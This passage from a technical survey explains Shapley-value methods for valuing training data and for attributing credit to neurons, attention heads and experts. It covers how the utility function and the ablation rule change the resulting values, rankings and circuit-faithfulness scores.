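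*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the method needs the validation data before training starts, though copies of the model saved at different stages could allow a later approximation. The original formulas also assume plain gradient descent, while large language models are normally trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter. Wang, Mittal and colleagues used plain gradient descent as an approximation, and *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) adapts the method to Adam.

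### Data that arrive in order

Under Data Shapley, identical examples get identical credit, even if one is a copy of the other. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that collects data from its creators, duplicates the entire set and trains a model on the originals and copies together. The copies contain no new information, but by symmetry the company gets half of the total value.

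Their remedy is to restrict the order of the players, as Frye and colleagues did for features. The analyst sorts the data into groups, $G_1$ to $G_m$, and earlier groups join first. Each group then gets exactly what it adds to the groups before it:

$$\sum_{i\in G_k}\phi_i=v(G_1\cup\dots\cup G_k)-v(G_1\cup\dots\cup G_{k-1}).$$

If A′ is a later copy of A, A gets 0.6 and A′ gets 0. When data arrive over time, each group can be one month's data, and its value measures what that month added to the data already collected. The analyst can estimate the values by sampling orderings, which still requires retraining, or compute them exactly with a nearest-neighbour learner.

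The order has to reflect something that deserves credit. Models usually improve quickly at first and slowly later, so the earliest group tends to receive most of the value even if its data are no better than the rest. That seems reasonable when one example is derived from another, but it is harder to defend when two people recorded the same thing independently and one submitted it a week later.

*Rethinking Data Value* (2025) applies the idea to markets that trade raw data, derived data and data services, where the analyst must specify which items count as players and what each one builds on. It also describes a rule for organisations that train a model together, in which the organisation that needs the model always comes first, so the others get credit only for what they add to its data.

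### Paying for an example and deleting it

The table gives the credits for the two copies and B. In the last row, the analyst who trains the model is also a player, as Jia and colleagues propose. A coalition without the analyst is then worth zero, however much data it has.

| Method | A | A′ | B | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | What would the model lose without this example alone? |
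| Data Shapley | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | What does it add on average, in a random order? |
| Asymmetric, A before A′ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | What does it add to the data that came before? |
| Data Shapley with an analyst | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | What is its share once the analyst's work counts too? |

Leave-one-out is a poor basis for payment. If two people independently supplied A and A′, neither would earn anything, although the model would score only 0.3 without both examples. Under Data Shapley, each person would earn 0.3, which seems fair. But if the person who supplied A submits it again, each of the three copies is worth 0.2, so she gets 0.4 and the other contributor gets 0.2. Treating people rather than examples as the players removes the incentive to submit duplicates, provided that nobody can register under two names. If A′ is a copy that somebody made of A, the asymmetric credits are the right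 ones.

Including the analyst as a player changes how credit is divided among the contributors, as well as their total. The analyst gets 0.55, and B now gets more than either copy. This is because B gets credit whenever it comes after the analyst in an ordering, while a copy must also come before the other copy.

None of these payments covers the cost of finding out what the data are worth. Mesana, Caporossi and Gambs (2025), in *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure*, simulated a buyer who wanted to predict which online reviews readers would find helpful. The buyer could reach the target accuracy with as little as 10 percent of the reviews, but had to examine noisy versions of all of them to choose which to use. Mesana and colleagues conclude that every contributor should receive a minimum payment. The simulation supports paying something for data that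 buyers assess and then reject, but does not show how much. Ghorbani and Zou themselves do not recommend paying people exactly the Data Shapley value of their data, and point out that this value ignores considerations such as privacy.

Leave-one-out gives the right answer for deletion as long as the developer deletes only one example. Removing A does not change performance and removing B lowers it by 0.3, whereas Data Shapley rates them equally. But the effect of deleting several examples is not generally the sum of their leave-one-out scores. A and A′ both score zero, yet deleting both lowers performance by 0.6, so the developer has to recompute the scores after each deletion.

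Data Shapley has a similar weakness when a developer wants to keep the best two of the three examples. A and B together score 0.9, and A and A′ only 0.6, but all three examples have the same value. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, find that choosing the examples with the highest values can select duplicates and can do worse than choosing at random. This happens because $n$ scores cannot capture the worth of $2^n$ subsets. To fix this, they compute separate values for each validation case and combine them with diminishing returns, so that a second copy of A counts for less once the first is in the set.

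A developer may also delete an example to make a model forget it, perhaps because it contains private information. If the example's leave-one-out score is zero, deleting it may not be enough, because the model can still learn the same information from A′, so the developer has to find and delete every copy.

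## How data values change with the utility function

Data Shapley requires a score for every subset of the training data, including subsets that nobody would train on in practice. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, argue that the developer's task determines only how to train and score a model on the full data set. Analysts have to decide how to handle the smaller sets, and reasonable decisions that leave the final model unchanged can lead to very different data values.

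### Choices that leave the model unchanged

One choice is how to value small subsets. Suppose a retailer fits an ordinary linear regression with 100 variables to 1,000 sales records. The regression has no unique solution on subsets of fewer than 100 records. The analyst could switch to a regularised regression, which still gives an answer when data are scarce, or treat these subsets as worth no more than an empty one. Some software has a default for small subsets, such as the data valuation package OpenDataVal, which ignores those with fewer than five examples.

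Data values also depend on the scale of the score, because they are calculated from differences between scores. Mean squared error and its square root rank models in the same order, so a developer can use either to pick the best model, but they can give different data values. A fall in mean squared error from 100 to 81 counts as 19 and a fall from 9 to 4 counts as 5, whereas on the square-root scale each counts as 1.

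For classifiers, the analyst must also decide how bad one kind of error is compared with another. Diehl and Wilson use a score known as net benefit,

$$\text{NB}(p)=T-\frac{p}{1-p}\,F,$$

where $T$ is the true positive rate, $F$ is the false positive rate, and $p$ sets the cost of a false positive. At $p=0.5$, the two rates have equal weight. At $p=0.6$, false positives count 1.5 times as much. Few analysts know the right ratio precisely enough to rule out either.

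The example with two copies of A shows how the first of these choices changes the values. A model trained on one or both copies scores 0.6, B adds 0.3 to any training set, and Data Shapley gives all three examples 0.3. Now suppose the analyst decides that one example is too little to train on, so that any single example scores 0. The full model still scores 0.9. In every order, the first example now adds nothing and the second gets the whole score of the pair. B comes second in two of the six orders, adding 0.9 each time, and third in two others, adding 0.3 each time. A adds 0.9 when it comes second after B, 0.6 when it comes second after A′, and nothing when it comes third. The new values are

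$$\phi_B=\frac{2(0.9)+2(0.3)}{6}=0.4,\qquad \phi_A=\phi_{A'}=\frac{0.9+0.6}{6}=0.25.$$

The table compares this change with squaring every score, which keeps all the models in the same order.

| Utility function | Data Shapley: A, A′, B | Leave-one-out: A, A′, B |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0, 0, 0.30 |
| Single examples count as untrained | 0.25, 0.25, 0.40 | 0, 0, 0.30 |
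| Squared scores | 0.24, 0.24, 0.33 | 0, 0, 0.45 |

Leave-one-out does not depend on how small subsets are treated, because it only compares the full data set with sets that lack one example. Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores also leaves its ranking unchanged, because it ranks examples by how low the score falls when each one is missing, and the function keeps those scores in the same order. The values can still change, as B's does when the analyst squares the scores.

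In a large data set, small subsets affect the Banzhaf value much less than the Shapley value. With 1,000 examples, subsets of fewer than 100 other examples carry a tenth of the Shapley weight and practically none of the Banzhaf weight. Changing how small subsets are scored therefore changes the Banzhaf value much less, but rescaling the score or changing the penalty for errors affects subsets of every size. In a small data set, the Banzhaf value can still change considerably. In the three-example game, treating single examples as untrained raises B's Banzhaf value from 0.3 to 0.525 and that of each copy from 0.3 to 0.375.

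### Payouts and rankings on real data

Diehl and Wilson measured these effects on five data sets, favouring medical and social topics. Four came from OpenDataVal and one recorded birth weights. They used logistic regression for the three classification tasks and ridge regression, a regularised linear regression, for the other two. They varied one choice at a time: the size below which a subset counts as untrained, up to a tenth of the data; the error measure, either mean squared error or its square root; and the value of $p$, between 0.5 and 0.6.

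For each example, Diehl and Wilson recorded the gap between its highest and lowest payout, scaled so that the average payout was 1. On a credit data set, changing only the treatment of small subsets produced a median gap of about 5, and gaps as large as 15 for some examples. Gaps this large are possible because some payouts are negative. Part of the gap may be sampling error, since the payouts were estimated from random subsets and noise tends to widen the gap between extremes.

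Rankings changed too. Shapley rankings were especially sensitive to the treatment of small subsets, which barely changed Banzhaf rankings. For the other two choices, the two methods were about equally unstable. Diehl and Wilson also considered dropping the lowest-valued 10 percent of examples, as developers might do to clean a data set. Between 2 and 5 percent of all examples could be either kept or dropped, depending on the utility function. If switching utility functions changes the decision for 4 percent of examples, a fifth of the dropped examples are different.

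A dishonest valuer could try several defensible utility functions and report the values from the one that most favours certain contributors. Diehl and Wilson prove that, for several kinds of choice, this takes little more computation than an honest valuation. An honest valuer can use the same comparison to report how much each payout depends on the utility function. Contributors would be better protected if they agreed on the utility function before anyone computed the values.

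Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, found similar instability when they switched between accuracy and the F1 score, two common measures of a classifier. The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the model finds. On each of eight data sets, they compared the two rankings of 100 training examples using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. For Data Shapley, the correlation was 0.95 on a breast cancer data set, −0.19 on data about passengers of the Titanic, and −0.47 on credit data, where examples that ranked high under one measure tended to rank low under the other.

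The Banzhaf rankings agreed more closely than the Shapley rankings on seven of the eight data sets, with correlations of 0.94 for the Titanic data and 0.87 for the credit data. On the Titanic data, the two performance measures agreed most closely on an example's contribution to medium-sized subsets, where the Banzhaf value puts most of its weight. The exception was Pol, where the correlation was 0.40 for Banzhaf and 0.67 for Shapley. So the Banzhaf value can also be steadier when the performance measure changes, but analysts should check this on their own data.

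Tamine and colleagues also found a cheap way to make such checks. If a utility function is a weighted sum of two others, additivity makes each data value the same weighted sum:

$$\phi_i(\alpha_1u_1+\alpha_2u_2)=\alpha_1\phi_i(u_1)+\alpha_2\phi_i(u_2).$$

An analyst who has computed the values for $u_1$ and $u_2$ can therefore rank the data for any mixture of the two without training another model. For a chatbot, the utilities might be helpfulness and harmlessness, and the analyst could see how far their relative weights can shift before the ranking changes much. The same method works approximately for accuracy and F1, which both depend on how often the classifier predicts "positive" and how often those predictions are correct.

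The validation data are also part of the utility function. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added random noise to the features of the validation cases, keeping the training data and the nearest-neighbour classifier fixed. The data values shrank towards zero and fewer were positive. Noise changes which training examples are closest to each validation case, so helpful and harmful contributions are more likely to cancel out. If a buyer adds noise to protect the privacy of the validation cases, contributors may therefore earn less for the same data. Shen and colleagues propose rescaling the values to match those from clean validation data, but this doesn't help someone who has only the noisy version.

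Even replacing the model with a close imitation can change the values. FreeShap, a method for large networks, avoids retraining by using kernel regression, which predicts from the similarities between examples. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (Shin, Rho and Kang, 2026) studies ways to speed up FreeShap by simplifying the table of similarities. It constructs cases in which a simplified table very probably leaves every prediction of the full model unchanged but gives some examples substantially wrong values. In the paper's experiments, two simplifications had similar prediction errors, but one reproduced the data values much better.

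### Choosing a training set by value

Developers sometimes use data values to choose a smaller training set, keeping the examples with the highest values. Some studies have found this much better than choosing at random, while others have found no advantage. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. It proves that an analyst who knows every example's Data Shapley value, but nothing else about the utility function, cannot guarantee better results than a coin toss when predicting which of two subsets would produce the better model.

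This is because very different utility functions can have the same Shapley values. Three unrelated examples that each add 0.3 to the utility of any training set have the same values as A, A′ and B. Any two of the unrelated examples score 0.6 together, but A and B score 0.9. An analyst who sees only the values cannot tell these cases apart.

The theorem allows for every conceivable utility function, and those of real models are less arbitrary. Wang and colleagues also prove that keeping the highest-valued examples is the best possible choice, for any number of examples, when the utility function has the form

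$$v(S)=f\Bigl(w_0+\sum_{i\in S}w_i\Bigr)$$

and $f$ is increasing. Each example then has a fixed weight, and a subset with a greater total weight never scores lower. The example with two copies does not have this form. A alone scores more than B alone, so A would need the larger weight, but then A and A′ would have to score at least as much together as A and B.

A mixture of good and bad data also favours Data Shapley. If replacing a bad example with a good one never lowers the score, Data Shapley ranks the good examples first. Wang and colleagues tested this by flipping some training labels and comparing Data Shapley's selections with 50,000 random subsets of each size. On the original data, the selections were at best slightly better than the average random subset. When many labels were flipped, they matched or beat the best random subset.

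Tian and colleagues attribute the failures to using overall validation accuracy as the utility function. The most useful training examples differ between validation cases, and a single value per example hides this. Their method, NASH, values examples separately for each validation case $c$, using a utility function $v_c$ that is 1 if the model classifies that case correctly and 0 otherwise. Computing $v_c$ requires no extra training, because measuring overall accuracy already involves checking every case.

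NASH relies on the assumption that a training example is consistently helpful or consistently harmful for a given validation case. If adding the example to some subsets turns a wrong prediction into a right one, adding it to other subsets never does the reverse. On a wind data set, with 10,000 sampled contributions for each pair of training and validation examples, the median violation rate was about 0.02 percent and the highest was 0.16 percent. The rate may be low partly because one example among 200 seldom changes a prediction. Under this assumption, Tian and colleagues prove that the sum of the Shapley values in a subset usually shows whether the model will classify the case correctly. The sum has to pass some threshold for the prediction to be correct.

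Since these thresholds are unknown, NASH uses a curve with diminishing returns and looks for the subset $M$ that maximises

$$\sum_c-\exp\Bigl(-\lambda\sum_{i\in M}\phi_i(v_c)\Bigr),$$

where $\lambda$ controls how quickly the returns diminish. It adds one example at a time, always choosing the one that raises the total most. In the example with two copies, suppose 60 percent of the validation cases need A or its copy, 30 percent need B, and the model gets the other 10 percent wrong whatever happens. For the first group, A and A′ have values of 1/2 each. For the second, B has a value of 1. With $\lambda=1$ and the total averaged over the cases, A raises it by 0.24 and B by 0.19, so NASH picks A first. A′ would then add only 0.14, while B would still add 0.19. NASH therefore picks B, and the pair scores 0.9.

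Tian and colleagues tested NASH on tabular data with 200 training and 2,000 validation examples, and on text data with the language models BERT and Llama 2. In their main tests, NASH beat both Data Shapley and random selection at every subset size. When they added wrong labels, Data Shapley improved, but NASH remained ahead. Once the Shapley values had been computed, NASH took about 53 seconds to choose 10,000 of 20,000 examples. They judged the selections by validation accuracy, which NASH is designed to increase, so the gains on new data could be smaller. Still, the results suggest that Data Shapley can be useful for selecting data if the analyst keeps the values for each validation case separate.

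### Finding wrong labels

Data values are more dependable for finding mislabeled examples, a task on which Ghorbani and Zou found Data Shapley better than leave-one-out. A mislabeled example tends to lower the score whatever other examples are present, so averaging its effect over subsets loses little information.

An analyst who wants to clean the labels may need a different utility function from one who wants to protect the most important data. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) reports tests of two nearest-neighbour utilities on 12 data sets with 5 percent of the labels flipped. One utility was the share of neighbours with the correct label, and the other was whether the majority vote was correct. Shapley values based on the share found flipped labels much better than Shapley or Banzhaf values based on the vote. A wrong label always lowers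 the share when it displaces a correct one, but it changes the vote only when the result is close. The vote was often better for finding the examples whose removal would most damage the classifier.

Shin and colleagues changed 10 percent of the labels in several text data sets and one image data set, then looked for the mislabeled examples among those with the lowest values. In most tests, their faster version of FreeShap found about as many mislabeled examples as the original. On film reviews, it was up to seven times faster. These tests compare two versions of Data Shapley, so they don't show whether either is better than other ways of finding errors.

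*Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) includes a broader comparison on emails from the energy company Enron, with 20 percent of the training labels flipped. Data Shapley was the best at identifying the flipped labels. But when the researchers restored labels in order of value, accuracy was slightly higher on average with a method based on the least core, another rule from cooperative game theory, so the method that finds the most errors may not find the most damaging ones.

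Data values computed with a substitute learner can also fail to match those for a language model. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) values demonstrations, the worked examples placed in a model's prompt. It ranked 1,960 demonstrations by their nearest-neighbour Shapley values and compared the highest and lowest 5 percent. The two groups did not differ significantly in their Shapley values for the language model itself ($p=0.28$). The top and bottom groups did differ significantly when the ranking was based on the language model's own responses ($p=0.005$).

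Some valuation methods can rank errors as the best data. *CAVA* (2026) studies images that are each labeled with a class they do not belong to, so a label is an error if it gives the true class. Two of the methods it tested, neither based on Shapley values, gave the errors the highest values at some error rates and the lowest at others. A developer should therefore inspect a sample of the lowest-valued examples before deleting them.

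If the only goal is to find wrong labels, Data Shapley may be unnecessary. The method in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) needs only the trained model and its labelled training examples, with no validation set or retraining. About 93 percent of the examples it counted as mislabelled really were, and it flagged at most 1 percent of a clean data set. Checking 5,000 examples took less than half a minute on one GPU. Retraining without the flagged examples raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by an average of 11.5 percentage points.

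## Neurons and attention heads as players: what replaces a removed component

Researchers remove a neuron or attention head from a trained network by overwriting its output while the network runs, a procedure known as *ablation*. The trained weights stay the same. A coalition is worth the score the network gets when every component outside the coalition has its output overwritten:

$$v(S)=\text{score}\bigl(M\text{ with }A_i(x)\text{ replaced by }r_i\text{ for every }i\notin S\bigr).$$

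Here $M$ is the network, $A_i(x)$ is the normal output of component $i$ for the input $x$, and $r_i$ is its replacement. Once the analyst has chosen the components and a score such as accuracy, the ablation rule, which sets $r_i$, determines the value function.

### Five replacement rules

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the common rules for replacing a removed component and add a new one, optimal ablation. They relate component importance to earlier work on variable importance, but they do not match the individual rules across the two fields, so the last column of the table is an analogy based on the definitions.

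| Rule | Replacement for $A(x)$ | Closest rule for an input feature |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Single baseline of zeros |
| Mean | The average of $A$ over a data set | Single baseline of averages |
| Resample | $A(x')$ for another input $x'$, drawn at random | Interventional draw from background data |
| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is an altered copy of $x$ | Baseline chosen to match the case being explained |
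| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage to the network's predictions | Single baseline fitted to the model |

In counterfactual ablation, the altered copy of a sentence about two people might be the same sentence with different names. The grammar and the other words stay the same, so the component loses mainly the information about names. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline with the same purpose, one that matches a loan applicant on everything she cannot change.

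The analogy with features does not hold for the components that remain in the coalition, because they normally keep computing from whatever inputs they receive. Ablating an early neuron therefore also changes the output of later ones, whereas a feature in the coalition keeps its actual value whichever other features are absent. In this respect ablation resembles the causal value function, with the advantage that the analyst knows the causal graph exactly, because it is the network's wiring.

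A small network shows how much the rule can matter. Component A outputs 8 for a photograph of a cat and 4 for a photograph of a dog, and component B always outputs −6. The network answers "cat" if the sum of the two outputs is above zero and "dog" otherwise. Half the photographs show cats, and the network is always right. For counterfactual ablation, suppose the analyst pairs each cat photograph with a dog photograph and vice versa. The table gives the accuracy for each coalition and the resulting Shapley values.

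| Rule | Neither intact | Only A | Only B | Both | Credit of A | Credit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mean, resample or optimal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Setting B to zero makes the sum positive for every photograph, so the network always answers "cat" and half its answers are wrong. Zero ablation therefore gives B as much credit as A. B always outputs −6, so replacing its output with its average changes nothing, and mean ablation gives B no credit. The network needs the −6, but B carries no information about the photograph. Counterfactual ablation replaces A's output with the signal for the other animal, which makes the network wrong every time instead of half the time and so doubles A's credit.

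### Neuron Shapley

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied Shapley values to the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. Each filter scans an image for one pattern. Ghorbani and Zou describe an absent filter as "zeroed out", but they fix its output at its average over a set of validation images, which is mean ablation as defined above. This blocks the information that the filter carries while preserving the average signal that reaches later layers.

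With so many players, even sampling random orders is slow. Ghorbani and Zou start each order with the full network and remove one filter at a time. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, they count the remaining contributions as zero. They also stop sampling a filter when its confidence interval places it clearly inside or outside the top 100. In a smaller network, most filters then needed fewer than 10,000 samples instead of about 100,000, and the values had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from the slower method.

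Importance was highly concentrated in a few filters. Ablating the ten filters with the highest values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74 to 38 percent, and ablating the top 20 lowered it to 8 percent. With the top 30 ablated, the network did no better than guessing. Ablating 20 random filters made no difference. When filters were ranked by neuron conductance, a gradient-based method, about twice as many had to be removed to do the same damage.

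The score can also measure how well the network recognises a single class. With this score, the important filters for zebras included one that responded to diagonal stripes, and those for dumbbells included one that responded to people with visible arms, who often appear in photographs of dumbbells. Removing the top 40 filters for a class badly damaged recognition of that class but left overall performance intact.

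Ghorbani and Zou also used Neuron Shapley values to repair a biased classifier. They trained SqueezeNet, which has 2,976 filters, to predict gender from photographs of celebrities. It was 98 percent accurate on these photographs but only 54.7 percent accurate for black women in PPB, a set of portraits that represents black and white women and men equally. They computed each filter's value for accuracy on PPB and ablated the filters with the most negative values. Accuracy for black women rose to 81.9 percent, and average accuracy on PPB rose from 84.9 to 91.7 percent. Accuracy on the celebrity photographs fell only slightly. Choosing filters by conductance instead raised average accuracy on PPB to 88.7 percent and required removing 105 filters, many more than Neuron Shapley needed.

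The repair required no retraining, and the ablation rule is suitable here because the repaired network runs with those filters fixed at their averages. However, PPB was used both to choose the filters and to test the result, so the gain on other portraits could be smaller. The removed filters lowered accuracy on these faces in this network, which is enough reason to remove them, but the experiment does not establish that they encode a bias.

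In a second repair, Ghorbani and Zou looked for the filters that helped an attacker fool Inception-v3 with tiny changes to an image. Ablating 16 of them cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100 to 0.1 percent, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 74 to 67 percent. But an attacker who knows which filters are missing can design a new attack that works.

### Attention heads and experts

Transformer language models contain *attention heads*, components that copy information from some words in a text to others. Most Shapley studies of heads use zero ablation. Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, multiply each head's output by a gate set to 1 to keep the head or 0 to remove it. They studied XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads, after training it on English text to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The value of a coalition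 is the model's accuracy with only its heads switched on, minus the accuracy with every head off.

They computed the values for 15 languages, using 512 examples of each, and removed the heads whose values were reliably negative, between four and nine per language. Accuracy rose in all 15 languages, and the gain was statistically significant in 12. In Chinese it rose from 73.5 to 77.2 percent, although a gradient-based ranking did equally well there. One head had a positive value for Swahili and a negative value for each of the other 14 languages.

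The largest gain came on another task, labelling words by part of speech, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy in Chinese from 50.2 to 62.6 percent. Removing 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3 percent, so part of the gain did not depend on which heads were removed. For seven of the 13 languages in this task, the method found no harmful heads and left the model unchanged.

Zero ablation is sensible for pruning, since a pruned head contributes exactly zero. Held and Yang also stop removing heads in each random order once fewer than half remain, to measure what a head does while most of the network is present. This in effect gives a different semivalue, because the Shapley value places half of its weight on the small coalitions they skip.

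In *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, Fekete and Bjerva (2024) used the same gates to study grammar in BERT and RoBERTa, two older English models. They computed a value for every head on each of 67 grammatical constructions, then grouped constructions with similar values. Related constructions often fell into the same group, though one group that mostly contained constructions with words like "ever" also included irregular past participles. Removing the top ten heads for one construction tended to hurt performance more within its group than outside it. This supports the idea that related constructions share heads, at least when removing a head means setting its output to zero.

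The method also works for larger components. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) studied Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 subnetworks called experts. The model uses two experts per layer for each token. They left out the outputs of absent experts and sampled 1,000 random orders, which took almost nine days on one GPU. They ranked the experts by their contributions to arithmetic and tested the ranking on school mathematics problems, where the full model was about 65 percent accurate. Removing the 40 highest-ranked experts reduced accuracy to zero, whereas removing the 70 lowest-ranked lowered it by only 14 percent.

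### Dividing the credit within one head

An attention head compares a *query* from the current word with a *key* from each available word, and the match determines how much of each word's *value vector* it copies. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, treat the query, key and value channels as players. They run the model on a clean prompt, such as a question about the capital of France, and a corrupted one, such as the same question about Italy. In this form of counterfactual ablation, channels in the coalition use their activations from the clean prompt, and the others use theirs from the corrupted prompt.

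The worth of a coalition, $v(C)$, measures how far the head's output points in the direction of the right answer. Saurez and colleagues find this direction by processing the two answer words, "Paris" and "Rome", separately and subtracting one internal representation from the other. Three players form only eight coalitions, so the Shapley values are computed exactly.

In a task where the model must supply a person's name, the method separated heads with different known roles. Heads that copy the name to the output got most of their credit through the query, while heads that help route information to the copying heads got most of theirs through the key.

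The division of credit depends on what the corrupted prompt changes. Suppose a head's output points to the right answer only if all three channels (query, key and value) are clean, and $v$ is 1 when it does and 0 otherwise. Each channel then gets 1/3. If the corrupted prompt leaves the keys unchanged, the key becomes a null player, and the query and value get 1/2 each. $v$ also scores only the head's own output, so the three credits do not show whether later layers use that output.

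### A game without ablation

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, defines a game that requires no ablation. For 500 mathematics problems, he recorded which position received the most attention from each head. The value of a coalition is the joint entropy $H$ of these records, a measure of how much they vary when taken together. To avoid calculating every coalition, he scores each head using only single heads and pairs:

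$$\phi_i=H_i+\tfrac12\sum_{j\ne i}I(i;j),$$

where $I(i;j)=H_i+H_j-H_{ij}$ is the mutual information between two heads, or how much the record of one reveals about the other.

The sign of the second term appears to be wrong. If $v$ is the joint entropy, two heads that duplicate each other are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, so the mutual information should be subtracted. For two identical heads with one bit of entropy each, the joint entropy is one bit and each head's Shapley value is 0.5, but Bouchaffra's formula gives each head 1.5. He first derives minus the entropy and then continues with plus the entropy. The final score combines a term from each version and, as a result, rewards redundancy.

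The entropy estimates also can't show whether heads are redundant if each problem produces a different record for every head. In that case, the mutual information between any two heads equals the natural logarithm of the number of problems, even if the heads are unrelated. For the 500 problems used here, that is about 6.215. Nearly every pair of heads in the first layer of BERT had this value, which Bouchaffra interprets as uniform redundancy. Measuring redundancy would require a much larger sample or a coarser record.

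The scores were still somewhat useful for pruning. Removing the lowest-scoring 20 percent of heads from GPT-2 raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing random heads raised it to about 38. When Bouchaffra removed no more than about 12 percent of the heads, random removal was sometimes better. Pruning intervenes on the network, but the scores are based only on observing it. A head with highly varied attention would score well even if later layers did not use its output, much as an observational value function can credit a feature that the model never uses.

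### Deleted and inserted information

An ablation can harm a network in two ways, which Li and Janson call *deletion* and *spoofing*. Deletion removes what the component conveyed about the input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of signals that no training input produced. Suppose a head passes on the name of the person who received a gift. Resample ablation, which replaces the head's output with its output for another sentence, deletes the right name and may also supply a wrong one. A network that assigns high probability to the wrong name makes a larger error than one that spreads probability over several names, and resample ablation counts the whole error as the head's importance.

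Li and Janson want to measure deletion alone. They call an ablation *total* if the replacement is independent of the input, which is true of the zero, mean, resample and optimal rules. All four delete everything the component conveyed about the input, so any difference in the damage they do must come from spoofing. For a fixed replacement $r$, let

$$g(r)=\mathbb E_x\,\mathcal L\bigl(M_{A\leftarrow r}(x),\,M(x)\bigr)$$

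be the average loss, which measures how far the ablated network's predictions are from the original ones. A total ablation that draws $r$ at random has a loss equal to the average of $g(r)$, and an average cannot be smaller than the minimum. The constant that minimises $g$ therefore does the least damage of any total ablation. Li and Janson find it approximately by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent.

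Counterfactual ablation is only partial, because the altered sentence keeps much of the original's information. Li and Janson still consider it the best of the earlier rules when a good altered sentence exists, because the unchanged words limit the conflict between signals. For many behaviours, such a sentence is hard to construct.

They compared the rules on the small version of GPT-2 using the indirect object identification task, in which the model reads a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to" and should continue with "Anna". They ablated one component at a time, either an attention head or an MLP block, the other main type of component in a transformer. The table shows how closely each rule's ranking of the components matched the counterfactual ranking, and the loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under each rule.

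| Rule | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Optimal loss as a share of this rule's loss, median |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over altered sentences | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median component, almost nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from the inserted zero rather than the missing information. Even mean ablation overstated the effect of losing that information by a factor of about three. For finding only the most important components, the rank correlations matter more, and they were nearly equal for mean and resample ablation.

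The constant used in optimal ablation can still pass information to later layers, as Li and Janson acknowledge. Analysts also fit it to one task, so it can supply a useful default answer that the component itself never provided. The main obstacle to using optimal ablation for Shapley values is the amount of computation, because the best constant for one component depends on which others are absent. Each coalition therefore requires its own optimisation, which Li and Janson already found too slow for search methods that compare many candidate sets of components.

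### How the rule changes the score of a circuit

Researchers usually test whether a small set of components, called a *circuit*, carries out a behaviour by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour remains. This test measures $v(C)$ for a single coalition $C$, the circuit, whereas a Shapley value averages a component's marginal contribution over many coalitions. Both results depend on what replaces the ablated components.

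Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested a well-known circuit for the name task in GPT-2. The circuit's score is the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one with only the circuit intact, as a percentage of the full model's preference. The researchers who found the circuit had reported a score of 87 percent, using mean ablation of whole components at particular word positions.

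Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in several ways. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole components. Ablating the connections between components instead gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100 percent in the version closest to the original hypothesis. Ablating at every word position lowered the scores, while using more sentences to compute the mean raised them. Results also varied widely between sentences under a single method, so an average near 100 percent can hide many sentences on which the circuit fails.

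To help explain the effect of the rule, Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because its weights came from a compiler instead of training. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection is necessary. Resample ablation replaces it with identical information from another input, so the connection seems unnecessary, like component B in the cat and dog network. Three automatic search methods had appeared to fail on this model because researchers had compared circuits found by resampling with a "true" circuit defined by zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same rule for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

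Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation rule is part of the task. In the name task, a circuit tested with zero ablation must include the components that make the model output a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves that behavior in place, so the circuit needs only the components that select the right name. A circuit can therefore be complete under mean ablation but incomplete under zero ablation.

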